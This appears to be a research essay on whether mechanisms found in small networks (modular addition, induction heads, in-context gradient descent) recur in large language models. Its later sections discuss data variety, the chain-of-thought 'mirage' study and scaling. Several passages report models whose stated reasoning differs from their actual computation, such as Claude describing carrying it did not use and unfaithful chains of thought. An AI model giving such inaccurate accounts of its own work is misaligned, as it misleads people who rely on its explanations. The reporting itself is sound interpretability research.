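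Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents each number as an angle and combines angles with two standard identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is 300 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. The cosine and sine of 300 degrees are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 150 degrees are −0.87 and 0.5. For the sum of the two angles, the angle-addition identities give a cosine of −0.43 + 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which correspond to 90 degrees, or three o'clock.

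The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c

This score is largest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. But with 113 numbers spaced evenly around one circle, the answers on either side would score 0.998, too close for a reliable choice. The network uses five circles, which separates the answers more clearly because consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart on them. If the five scores count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and its two neighbours total about −2 each.

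The evidence for this account is unusually good. Five cosine terms explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with these terms, the network's error on new pairs fell. Removing the frequencies of these five terms reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### The clock and the pizza

Other small networks fit this account less well. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They called the method described above the "clock" and found another, the "pizza", in a network whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value.

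The pizza method also puts numbers on a circle, but it finds the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 5 is in the direction of half past seven, and the midpoint between 1 and 2 is in the direction of half past one. Both pairs add up to 3 on a clock, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore identify the sum by finding the line, whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. This needs only averages and absolute values, which the network's other layers can compute easily, whereas the clock method has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do.

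The pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 12 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 3 and 9, although on a clock the first pair adds up to 6 and the second to 12. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. Its accuracy was 32.8 percent with only one of its circles, 91.4 percent with three, and 100 percent with six.

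This weakness appears in the formulas for the output scores, where w is the angle between consecutive numbers:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the scores smaller when a and b are far apart on the circle. After Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the first network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75 percent. A researcher who knew only about the clock might have accepted 75 percent as confirmation. Zhong and colleagues needed a second hypothesis, and a measurement for which the two hypotheses predicted different results, to reject the clock for this network.

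Changing how much a network used attention could switch it between two methods of solving the same task. The switching point also depended on the network's width. So networks trained on the same task could end up with different methods because of design choices unrelated to the data.

Many networks did not clearly use either method. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles by the study's strict criterion, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two, three or four layers did. These figures partly reflect the settings Zhong and colleagues chose, including weak attention. Still, the best-understood solution became rarer in deeper networks, which is not encouraging because large language models have dozens of layers.

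### Are the two methods really different?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between the clock and the pizza. They analyzed a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouping the first-layer neurons that used the same frequency and treating each group as a whole. In both networks, the inputs to the neurons formed the filled disc that Zhong and colleagues had associated with the pizza, and two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not arise naturally.

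Their argument depends on a model in which each first-layer neuron adds, rather than multiplies, one wave that depends on a and another that depends on b. If the two waves always have the same offset, the group forms a disc. If the offsets are independent, it forms a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case can produce the clock's circle. Most of the networks they examined formed discs, but a design that keeps the two numbers separate at the start formed a torus. A simple projection turns a torus into a disc, so they place both in one family.

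Whether this restores universality depends on how much detail counts as part of the mechanism. Zhong and colleagues found that swapping the roles of a and b affected how the clock network's outputs responded to small changes, but made little difference in the pizza network. The same shape in one layer does not remove this difference, though the networks clearly have more in common than their names suggest.

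*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a description that covers both. It compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each frequency in the network narrows down the answer, and several together identify it.

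A poor choice of analysis can also make one mechanism look like two. Earlier studies suggested that networks learn modular multiplication by a messier method than addition, since they seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they only seemed to because the analysis put the numbers in the wrong order. In arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting with 3 to the power 0. To multiply 2 by 6, a network can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3 to the power 5. The result is 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. With the numbers in this order, the multiplication network uses only a few frequencies and multiplies by adding exponents.

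The trigonometric solution also appears outside transformers that predict symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model to do modular addition with images. The model showed grokking, and its internal features followed the same trigonometric identities. This evidence comes from the simplest version of the task, in which each number always has the same image. The result makes the solution seem less likely to be specific to one architecture, but the task was still artificial.

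### Addition inside language models

Researchers have also found waves in language models, even though these models do not learn addition as a separate task and ordinary addition does not start again after 113. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three models with six to eight billion parameters represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The one that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, and the straight line gives the number's size.

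Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models combine the helices for two numbers using a version of the clock algorithm, and they support this by intervening on the models' internal activity. But they could not isolate the step in which a model applies the trigonometric identities, so the evidence for the helices is stronger than the evidence for the clock algorithm.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the probability of answers that fit it. Many of these neurons together support the correct answer, though none computes the sum alone. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

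In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer and another works out the last digit from 6 and 9. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. Researchers therefore cannot rely on a model's account of its own method to identify the mechanism.

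These three accounts may describe parts of the same process. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 could count as a heuristic, as part of the path for the last digit, or as one peak of a wave that repeats every ten numbers. But if the heuristics account is right, there may be no general procedure behind the individual patterns, and the model could fail on numbers that few of the patterns cover. Under the clock account, its behaviour should be more regular.

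More recent work suggests that at least one large model uses a general procedure. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues (2026) that Llama-3.1-8B reuses one compact set of circuits for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Even for months, these circuits use circular representations based on the decimal system in which people write numbers, whereas a small network trained only on months would presumably learn a circle of twelve.

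A model that reuses one circuit for several tasks may still use more than one circuit for a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual method looks for one circuit per task and so assumes that a model processes all examples in the same way. It found that circuits for different versions of a task can share few connections, and that a circuit found on one version may reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another. A large model might therefore use mechanism M for some instances of B and something else for the rest.

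### Gradient descent inside the prompt

The third mechanism is a more ambitious explanation of in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a transformer can carry out gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a network, while it reads the prompt. In this account, the transformer's own parameters stay fixed, but its layers compute what a much simpler model would predict if it were trained this way on the examples in the prompt.

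They used linear regression, as in the work of Raventós, Paul and colleagues on task diversity, with example pairs xᵢ, yᵢ and a new input x. The simple model predicts w · x, and its error on the examples is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Each step of gradient descent moves w in the direction that reduces this error fastest. If w starts at zero, one step of size η gives

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

so the prediction for the new input is

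w · x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

An attention head can compute the same sum. It takes the dot product xᵢ · x of each example input with the new input, and uses the results to weight the example outputs yᵢ. This requires linear attention, which omits the usual step of converting the weights to positive numbers that add up to 1.

Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the step size is 0.1. The sum of yᵢxᵢ is 2 + 8 = 10, so w becomes 1 after one step. The prediction for x = 3 is then 3, while the correct answer is 6. A second step raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. A transformer with more layers could perform more steps and get closer.

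The algebra proves only that a transformer could work this way. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on such prompts and found that one layer of linear attention made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks matched an improved version of gradient descent. This is good evidence about those networks, which were trained only on regression.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, asked whether the same is true of language models trained on natural text. One of their objections is that the sum in the formula doesn't depend on the order of the examples in the prompt, but language models' answers often do. They also tested a language model with seven billion parameters by putting examples in its prompt and, separately, training it on the same examples by gradient descent. The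 two methods changed the model's outputs in different ways.

Neither result rules out every version of the hypothesis. Gradient descent depends on the order of the examples when it takes them one at a time. The small transformers imitate the training of a simple internal model, while ordinary fine-tuning changes the language model itself, so the two need not produce the same answers. But the hypothesis is hard to test unless its defenders specify which internal model the language model trains and where that model's parameters are.

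The work on induction heads is another reason for doubt. Olsson and colleagues considered whether in-context learning might come from an optimization procedure inside the model, but they saw no evidence of one, and the copying rule explained most of the effect in their small models. Their networks were trained on text, whereas those of von Oswald and colleagues were trained on regression. Small transformers can therefore learn from the prompt in at least two ways, so a researcher who wants to extrapolate to a large model has to choose which small network to start from. Raventós and colleagues found that even among networks trained on regression, the method depends on how diverse the training tasks were.

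### Several explanations for one small network

The main worry so far has been that the large network might use a different mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) question whether researchers can identify a single mechanism even in a tiny network. They trained one to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

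There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either case. The two procedures always give the same output but have different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could compute XOR with everything else removed, and found 85. They then looked for logical operations that matched the activity of the neurons in each circuit, and found 536 valid interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

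They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate procedures and looking for places where the network might carry out each one. To test a match, they changed the neurons' activity and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. Both procedures passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of assigning their steps to neurons. This is more troubling than the first result because researchers usually regard such interventions as their best evidence.

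The number of circuit interpretations rose steeply with network size. The median was 38 for networks with two neurons in each hidden layer. With five, it was about 910,000, even though Méloux and colleagues left out the circuits that used most of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. Large models are much bigger but are also trained on far more tasks, and we can't tell from this experiment which difference would affect the number of explanations more at that scale. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but those layers again contained only a handful of neurons.

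Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks and tasks are very different from large language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should explain why. Rival explanations can fit XOR especially easily because it has only four basic inputs. The modular addition network was tested on 12,769 pairs, which give a wrong account many more chances to fail. But the dispute over the clock shows that the problem is not limited to XOR. Years after Nanda and colleagues published their account, researchers still disagree about what the first layer of such networks computes.

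One reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss themselves, is that an explanation need not be the only valid one if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make the same predictions. The reply is reasonable if the aim is to control the small network. It helps much less with the argument from shared mechanism, because explanations that agree about the small network may disagree about the large one. Someone who chose the wrong explanation might look for it in the large model, fail to find it, and wrongly conclude that nothing had carried over.

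Another response is to describe mechanisms more coarsely. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, for example, treat a whole group of neurons as one object. Many neuron-by-neuron accounts may then be versions of the same account. A coarser description is also more likely to hold in a large model, but it is less useful for predicting how that model will behave. For example, knowing that a model represents numbers with waves is not enough to predict which sums it will get wrong.

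### Which parts recurred

The evidence from language models supports parts of the first two mechanisms, but not the full explanations:

| Small-network mechanism | What recurred in pretrained language models | What did not recur or remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Heads that continue repeated text, and their effect on the prediction of later tokens | A leading role in few-shot learning, and a single internal method of copying |
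| Addition on circles | Circular representations of numbers | The spacing of the circles, the step that combines two numbers, and whether one procedure covers all sums |
| Gradient descent in the prompt | Better answers after examples, which is the behaviour to be explained | The gradient steps themselves |

Training data may explain much of this pattern. Repeated names and phrases are common in ordinary text, so copying is as useful to a large language model as to a small one. The large model's training data also contains many numbers, but they are in decimal notation and mixed with other text. Prompts that consist only of regression problems are rare on the web, and the mechanism that depends on them has the weakest support.

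A mismatch may also mean that the small network is the unusual one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a general theory of how networks learn is emerging, but they expect it to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. A network that trains on a single rule for thousands of passes may find a solution simple enough to write down in a few lines. That simplicity makes the network worth studying, but it is also a reason to expect a less tidy solution in a model that learned addition from web pages.

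## What changes when the data become natural and the network large?

A small network trained on triangles and a large model trained on pictures from the web differ in both data and size. If a finding from the small network does not hold in the large model, either difference could be responsible. To find out which, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed, for instance by giving the small network richer data or by training a larger network on the same triangles. The answer matters for planning experiments because a university group can fix a problem with its data by writing a better data generator, but a problem of size may require more computing power than the group can afford.

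### Does richer experience change what a network learns?

In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a system learns something fundamentally different when it has more examples and when those examples capture more of the real world's complexity. The best solution to a toy problem may therefore be a poor guide to how a system solves the problem at scale. He adds that a system that must handle many tasks may solve each one differently from a system that handles only that task.

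One of his main examples is a study he worked on. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained a network to control an agent in a simulated world. The agent earned a reward for carrying out short instructions. In one task, it learned to lift ten objects but to put only three of them on a bed. The test was to put the other seven on the bed.

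Hill and colleagues built this task in two worlds, a flat grid that the agent saw from above and a three-dimensional room that it saw from its own position. The instructions and the split between training and test objects had the same structure in both. Agents in both worlds mastered the training instructions, but on new ones they succeeded 63 percent of the time in the room and only 40 percent in the grid. On a second task, which tested new combinations of colour and shape, agents succeeded 97 percent of the time in three dimensions and 91 percent in two. With only five agents in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

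In the first task, success rose from 40 to 60 percent when Hill and colleagues kept the flat grid but centred the view on the agent, so the third dimension was not the main reason for the gap. They think centring helped because the agent always appeared in the same place in its own view, which made it easier to reuse what it had learned. Hiding part of the grid without centring the view did not help in the same way.

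The study therefore supports Lampinen's claim that the setting matters, but it also shows that a small synthetic experiment can identify which property of a setting is important. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that every world in the study was artificial, and they found the important property of the richer world by adding it to the simpler one.

The number of objects also seems to matter a lot. In an earlier version of the task with more objects, agents in the three-dimensional room succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Hill and colleagues reduced the number to ten so that the room would match the grid. The two versions differed in other ways too, but having fewer objects may have lowered the agents' success rate as much as the flat world did.

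A more direct test of the effect of variety used instructions such as "find something that is not a box". The room contained two objects, so an agent guessing at random would be right half the time.

| Words the agent learned to negate | Success on training words | Success on new words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With six words, the agent did worse than chance and often went to the object it should have avoided. The network was the same in all three rows, so the failure came from the data. A researcher who had run only the six-word experiment might have wrongly concluded that this kind of network cannot learn what "not" means.

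Lampinen gives the most weight to another comparison from the study. Hill and colleagues trained an agent to walk to a named object, such as a red ball, and trained a nearly identical network to pick out the object in a single still image. On new combinations of colour and shape, the agent was right every time and the image network was right 80 percent of the time. The agent saw each object from many angles, which probably helped. But it also learned from rewards instead of correct labels, and it learned the training instructions more completely, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of richer images.

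### Variety and quantity

Richer datasets are often larger too, so it is hard to tell whether variety or quantity helped. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) separates the two by keeping the number of training images fixed. Diffusion models got better at unseen combinations when the images covered more combinations, but not when they showed the same combinations more often. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) similarly reports that language models generalized their skills better when the training data combined those skills in more ways.

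The effect also appears in natural text. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained language models on natural text after removing every example of the rare construction they wanted to test, such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" goes with a plural. More varied words helped the models handle the construction they had never seen. According to Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, the models did this by combining pieces of simpler constructions.

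This design keeps much of the control of a small synthetic experiment without requiring an invented language. The researchers knew which construction was missing because they had removed it, and the rest of the text was natural. The result also makes it less likely that variety helps only because artificial data are monotonous.

More variety has therefore changed results in the same direction in several quite different systems, although the sharp threshold for regression tasks may not exist for verbs or pictures.

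### Simple tests and simple training

A reader who replied to Lampinen's essay defended simple experiments on the grounds that people in vision studies have already spent a lifetime looking at the world, so artificial pictures test the solution their brains have learned. On this view, a network that is supposed to see as people do should also respond to those pictures as people do, however well it handles ordinary photographs.

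This defends simple tests well, but small synthetic experiments also use simple training. The people in the reader's example grew up among ordinary objects, while the network was trained only on coloured shapes. The reply better supports giving simple tests to large models. For example, researchers could ask Stable Diffusion for a small blue triangle and learn something about the solution it reached after training on web pictures.

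Carvalho and Lampinen also value simple experiments and want to extend them. They compare relying on simple experiments alone to studying the heart only in people who are lying down. The measurements would be reliable, but they wouldn't show how the heart responds to running. To learn how breathing affects heart rate, doctors could control people's breathing while those people sit, speak and run. Similarly, a researcher can vary one property of the data in several settings of increasing complexity.

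Simple tests can also make a learner look less capable than it is. In a standard laboratory task with two choices, mice need about 10,000 trials to reach 67 percent accuracy. Carvalho and Lampinen contrast this with an experiment in which mice explored a labyrinth with 63 junctions and found an efficient route to a reward after receiving it about ten times. The two tasks are too different to compare learning speeds directly, but anyone who had seen only the first would have badly underestimated the mice.

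A small task can also make two mechanisms look the same. Suppose someone walking to a music school passes a café and later wants to go to the café. They might work out the route when they need it, or they might have rehearsed it in advance and remembered it. Only a larger world can separate these explanations, because in a small one, as Carvalho and Lampinen point out, working out a route takes so little time that it is hard to distinguish from remembering one.

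A richer setting may help with some abilities and not others. Lampinen writes that he has seen little evidence from controlled experiments that experience of a physical world improves language models on tests that involve only language.

### A "mirage" made of letters

Many language models produce a chain of thought, which is text that sets out intermediate steps before the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) proposed that this text reproduces patterns from the training data and fails when a question departs from them. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what most commercial models were trained on, so the researchers trained their own transformers from scratch and tested them on artificial letter puzzles. The study led to a dispute about whether language models can reason.

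The main experiments used two operations on strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. Given APPL and the instruction to apply F1 and then F2, the network should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer, CCYN.

With two operations there are four possible pairs, counting repetitions. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on some pairs and tested them on another:

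| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Correct intermediate step | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the network performed the first operation correctly and then gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues explain that the network followed the most similar pattern from training. In the first row, for example, F2 had only been followed by F1 during training, so the network could do well there without checking the instruction after F2.

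The last two rows show the opposite pattern. F1 and F2 give the same final string in either order, so a network that used the familiar order reached the right answer through the wrong intermediate step. Zhao and colleagues describe this as unfaithful reasoning. But these networks had seen only one instruction in training, so they could fit the training data without learning to read it. Order does matter when F2 is combined with a new operation that reverses the string, and when Zhao and colleagues tested this combination, the networks got both the steps and the answer wrong.

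Two further tests also gave a score of zero, but they are not evidence of poor reasoning. Their training data contained only one of the two operations, and the question asked for the other. Nothing in the data showed what the label for that operation meant, so a person with the same information would have failed too.

The networks generalized just as poorly to new lengths. After training only on strings of four letters, they got every string of three or five letters wrong, and often added or dropped letters to make the output fit the familiar length. They did better when Zhao and colleagues packed the training text so that it exposed them to a range of lengths, just as more varied data had helped the agent that had to learn "not".

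The networks failed on new pairs of operations, but they quickly learned a new pair after additional training in which only about 0.015 percent of the data showed it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that success depends on having seen similar patterns. The networks may instead have already been able to perform each operation and needed only a few examples to connect it to the new instruction, as with the hidden abilities that Park and colleagues found in diffusion models. Accuracy alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

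Park and colleagues' networks were also trained on only three of the four combinations, yet they eventually learned to draw the missing one. Those networks were small too, so neither the missing combination nor small size is enough to explain the failure. The kind of task or the rest of the training must also matter.

### What the mathematics proves

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem. Let R_train be the average error on n training examples, R_test the expected error on the test distribution, and B the largest possible error on one example. Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

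R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

This sets an upper limit on the error, and the limit rises as the distributions move apart. But if a pair of operations never appears in training, the test questions do not overlap with the training questions, so Δ is 1. The limit is then at least 2B, although the error cannot exceed B. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect failure, since it would hold even for a network that answered every new question perfectly.

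In a second theorem, Zhao and colleagues derive that the chance of success falls exponentially as a question becomes more unfamiliar. They assume that every new letter, operation or combination multiplies that chance by a factor below 1. The decline follows from this assumption, so only the experiments can provide evidence that real networks behave this way.

### Is the small network to blame?

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke argued that the letter puzzles cannot support broad conclusions about reasoning models. He objects that the puzzles require computation, not reasoning, because each has a fixed procedure, whereas reasoning models choose between approaches, detect mistakes and change direction. He also objects that a network of about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason, and that the study never compares the networks with people, who also do badly outside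 their areas of expertise.

The objection about the puzzles is persuasive, because a task with only one correct next step cannot show whether a model would recover from a wrong step. But a system that reasons well should also be able to carry out a fixed procedure reliably, so the puzzles may test part of what reasoning requires. The comparison with people is most relevant to the tests with an unexplained operation. It is less relevant to the first two rows of the table, since many people who had learned both operations from three of the pairs could probably work out the fourth.

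In a later version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues answered the objection about size, at least for their own data, by training networks with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch. The larger networks did better on questions close to the training data, but as the questions became less familiar, they failed in the same way as the smaller ones. A larger network therefore does not solve the problem if its data remain this narrow, though it might make better use of richer data, which these experiments did not test.

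The later version also includes two pretrained language models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned them on the letter puzzles, both models answered every question of the familiar kind correctly, but Llama scored only 8.52 percent and Qwen 0.01 percent on a new combination of operations. After training on puzzles with two operations, both models scored zero on puzzles with one operation. On puzzles with three, Llama scored zero and Qwen 0.26 percent.

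Zhao and colleagues see this as confirmation that their account applies to real language models. But the models could perform two operations in a row and failed when asked for only one, which suggests that fine-tuning had taught them to always write out two steps. The result shows an effect of narrow fine-tuning, and we can learn little from it about how the original models reason.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) gives a related warning. Researchers sometimes train a language model to have a particular trait, such as a false belief, to test whether their tools can find it. Minder and colleagues found that this narrow fine-tuning leaves traces inside the model that make the trait unusually easy to find, so a tool that succeeds on such a model might miss a trait that developed gradually during broader training. In both cases,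 the network is large but the last stage of its training resembles a small synthetic experiment.

A fairer test would use Llama and Qwen without further fine-tuning, explain both operations in the prompt and ask for all four pairs. A failure would then be harder to blame on fine-tuning.

The study's wording also made the gap between the systems easy to overlook, because Zhao and colleagues call all their networks large language models, even those with 62,000 parameters. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reported the results as a challenge to the idea that large language models can think.

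### What large reasoning models have shown since

Large reasoning models are language models trained further to write long chains of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026, one of OpenAI's models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Because the problem was open, its solution could not have been in the training data. This result counts against the broad claim that chains of thought help only with problems much like those in training.

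Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher at Arizona State University, takes a view closer to that of Zhao and colleagues. He thinks these models perform "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning, and assemble a plausible solution from familiar pieces. A new proof could contain many familiar steps. But if even the solution to an open problem counts as close to the training data, the theory needs an independent measure of closeness. Otherwise, its supporters can explain any result by deciding afterwards whether the problem was familiar. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure closeness accurately for models whose training data are secret.

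Their observation that a model's answer does not always depend on its written steps has held up better. According to Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati's group replaced correct chains of thought with incorrect or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Another group found that 30 to 60 percent of the steps open reasoning models wrote for mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answer. In an earlier experiment at New York University, strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought, which also counts against Goedecke's view that reasoning requires human language.

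Mismatches therefore appear in both small and large systems, but perhaps for different reasons. The letter networks produced them when given an unfamiliar instruction. The large models produced them on ordinary benchmark questions, so unfamiliarity may not be the cause there. Neither result shows that the models' answers are unreliable, since a model can reach a correct answer through a process that its written steps do not describe.

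Evidence of failure in large models also goes out of date. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on sufficiently complex puzzles. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that a quirk of training caused this, and that newer models, starting with GPT-5.5, no longer have that quirk. He has an interest in saying so, but the researchers interviewed for the article all accepted that failures in smaller, open models may not occur in the latest ones.

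### The training method is a third difference

Large reasoning models also differ from the letter networks in how they are trained. Zhao and colleagues trained their networks to predict the next token in worked examples. Developers of reasoning models add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems itself and receives a reward for correct answers.

This difference might explain part of the failure to combine operations. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on artificial string operations much like those in the letter puzzles. The models learned to combine operations they already knew, and the improvement carried over to a different task if they had first learned the basic skills for that task. Training on the same data by next-token prediction produced neither effect. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable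 Modules* (2026) used an extended version of the string task and also found that reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on combinations.

Other experiments found that reinforcement learning alone was not enough to teach models to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of small problems in a finite number system. If their earlier training included some chains of two problems, reinforcement learning improved their performance on chains of three to five. Without those examples it did not help, although the models could solve the individual problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69 percent, but models that had mastered two skills usually could not solve problems that needed both.

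The choice of data probably explains some of this disagreement. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that a transformer trained by reinforcement learning on problems of at most four steps could solve problems of up to eleven. According to its full title, this happens "only with the right data". A small experiment that uses only next-token prediction could therefore underestimate a large reasoning model for reasons unrelated to size.

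### Increasing size on controlled data

Researchers can measure the effect of size by training larger networks on data they still control. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained video models of different sizes on simulations of moving and colliding objects. The models did very well on scenes within the range of the training data, and larger-scale training improved their performance on new combinations of familiar conditions. They failed on scenes outside that range, such as those with unfamiliar speeds, even when scaled up.

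A larger experiment may therefore remove failures on new combinations but not on unfamiliar speeds, so whether scaling looks promising depends on which of the two is tested. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current video models capture regularities such as objects falling downwards but do not enforce physical laws. This fits the result for unfamiliar speeds, but the similarity is only suggestive, because it is much harder to say which speeds and collisions are missing from a collection of web videos.

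*Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (Redhardt et al., 2025) reports that ordinary networks learned to combine parts of tasks when both the data and the network became large enough, but only if the training set covered enough of the possible tasks. This suggests that the letter puzzles could be limited more by their small number of operations than by the size of the networks. With only two operations, a network can learn which one usually comes next, whereas with fifty operations and many different pairs, it would have to use both instructions.

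Researchers cannot easily check this explanation in a commercial language model. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that the training data is largely unknown, so a correct answer may mean the model has already seen the combination. It also warns that many positive results in smaller experiments may come from the design of the benchmark. Larger models usually train on more data, so they are more likely to have seen any particular combination. If they do better on supposedly new ones, some of the improvement may come from the data.

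### Pushing a small network into the right regime

Sometimes a small network fails to show a problem because its learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move in each step, is too low. Large transformers can become unstable during training, so that the error shoots up, even when small transformers train smoothly with the same settings. *Small-Scale Proxies for Large-Scale Transformer Training Instabilities* (Wortsman et al., 2023) reproduced such instabilities in small networks by raising the learning rate.

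A textbook example shows how a higher learning rate can imitate the effect of size, although the instabilities in transformers have more complicated causes. Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and its error is ½cw², where c measures how steeply the error curves. With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent changes w to

(1 − ηc)w

If the learning rate η is 0.1 and c is 5, the parameter w halves at every step and training converges. If c is 25 in a larger network, the same learning rate multiplies w by −1.5 at every step, so w changes sign each time and its magnitude grows without limit. Raising the learning rate to 0.5 in the small network also gives a factor of −1.5 and reproduces the divergence.

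Researchers should therefore be careful about concluding that a phenomenon exists only in large models, since it may also exist in small ones under settings they have not tried. Similar caution applies to data. In the experiment on "not", the agent's ability to negate new words appeared only when it had learned enough words. But researchers who adjust a small system until it behaves like a large one can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason. It helps to check whether the same remedies work in both systems.

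### Which difference explains which failure?

Where researchers have changed one factor at a time, they can say something about the cause of a failure:

| Failure | What happened when researchers changed one factor | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| An agent misunderstands "not" with new words | The same network improved when it trained on more words | Data |
| An agent in a grid cannot put familiar objects in a new place | Centring the view removed most of the gap with the three-dimensional room | Data |
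| Training becomes unstable in large transformers | Small networks showed the same problem at a higher learning rate | Size, in combination with the learning rate |
| Letter networks cannot apply a new pair of operations | Networks of up to 3 billion parameters still failed | Data or training method |
| Video models get unfamiliar physics wrong | Scaling did not remove the failure | Unclear, but more than a lack of size |
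| The written steps do not match the answer | Nobody has isolated one factor across small and large systems | Unclear |

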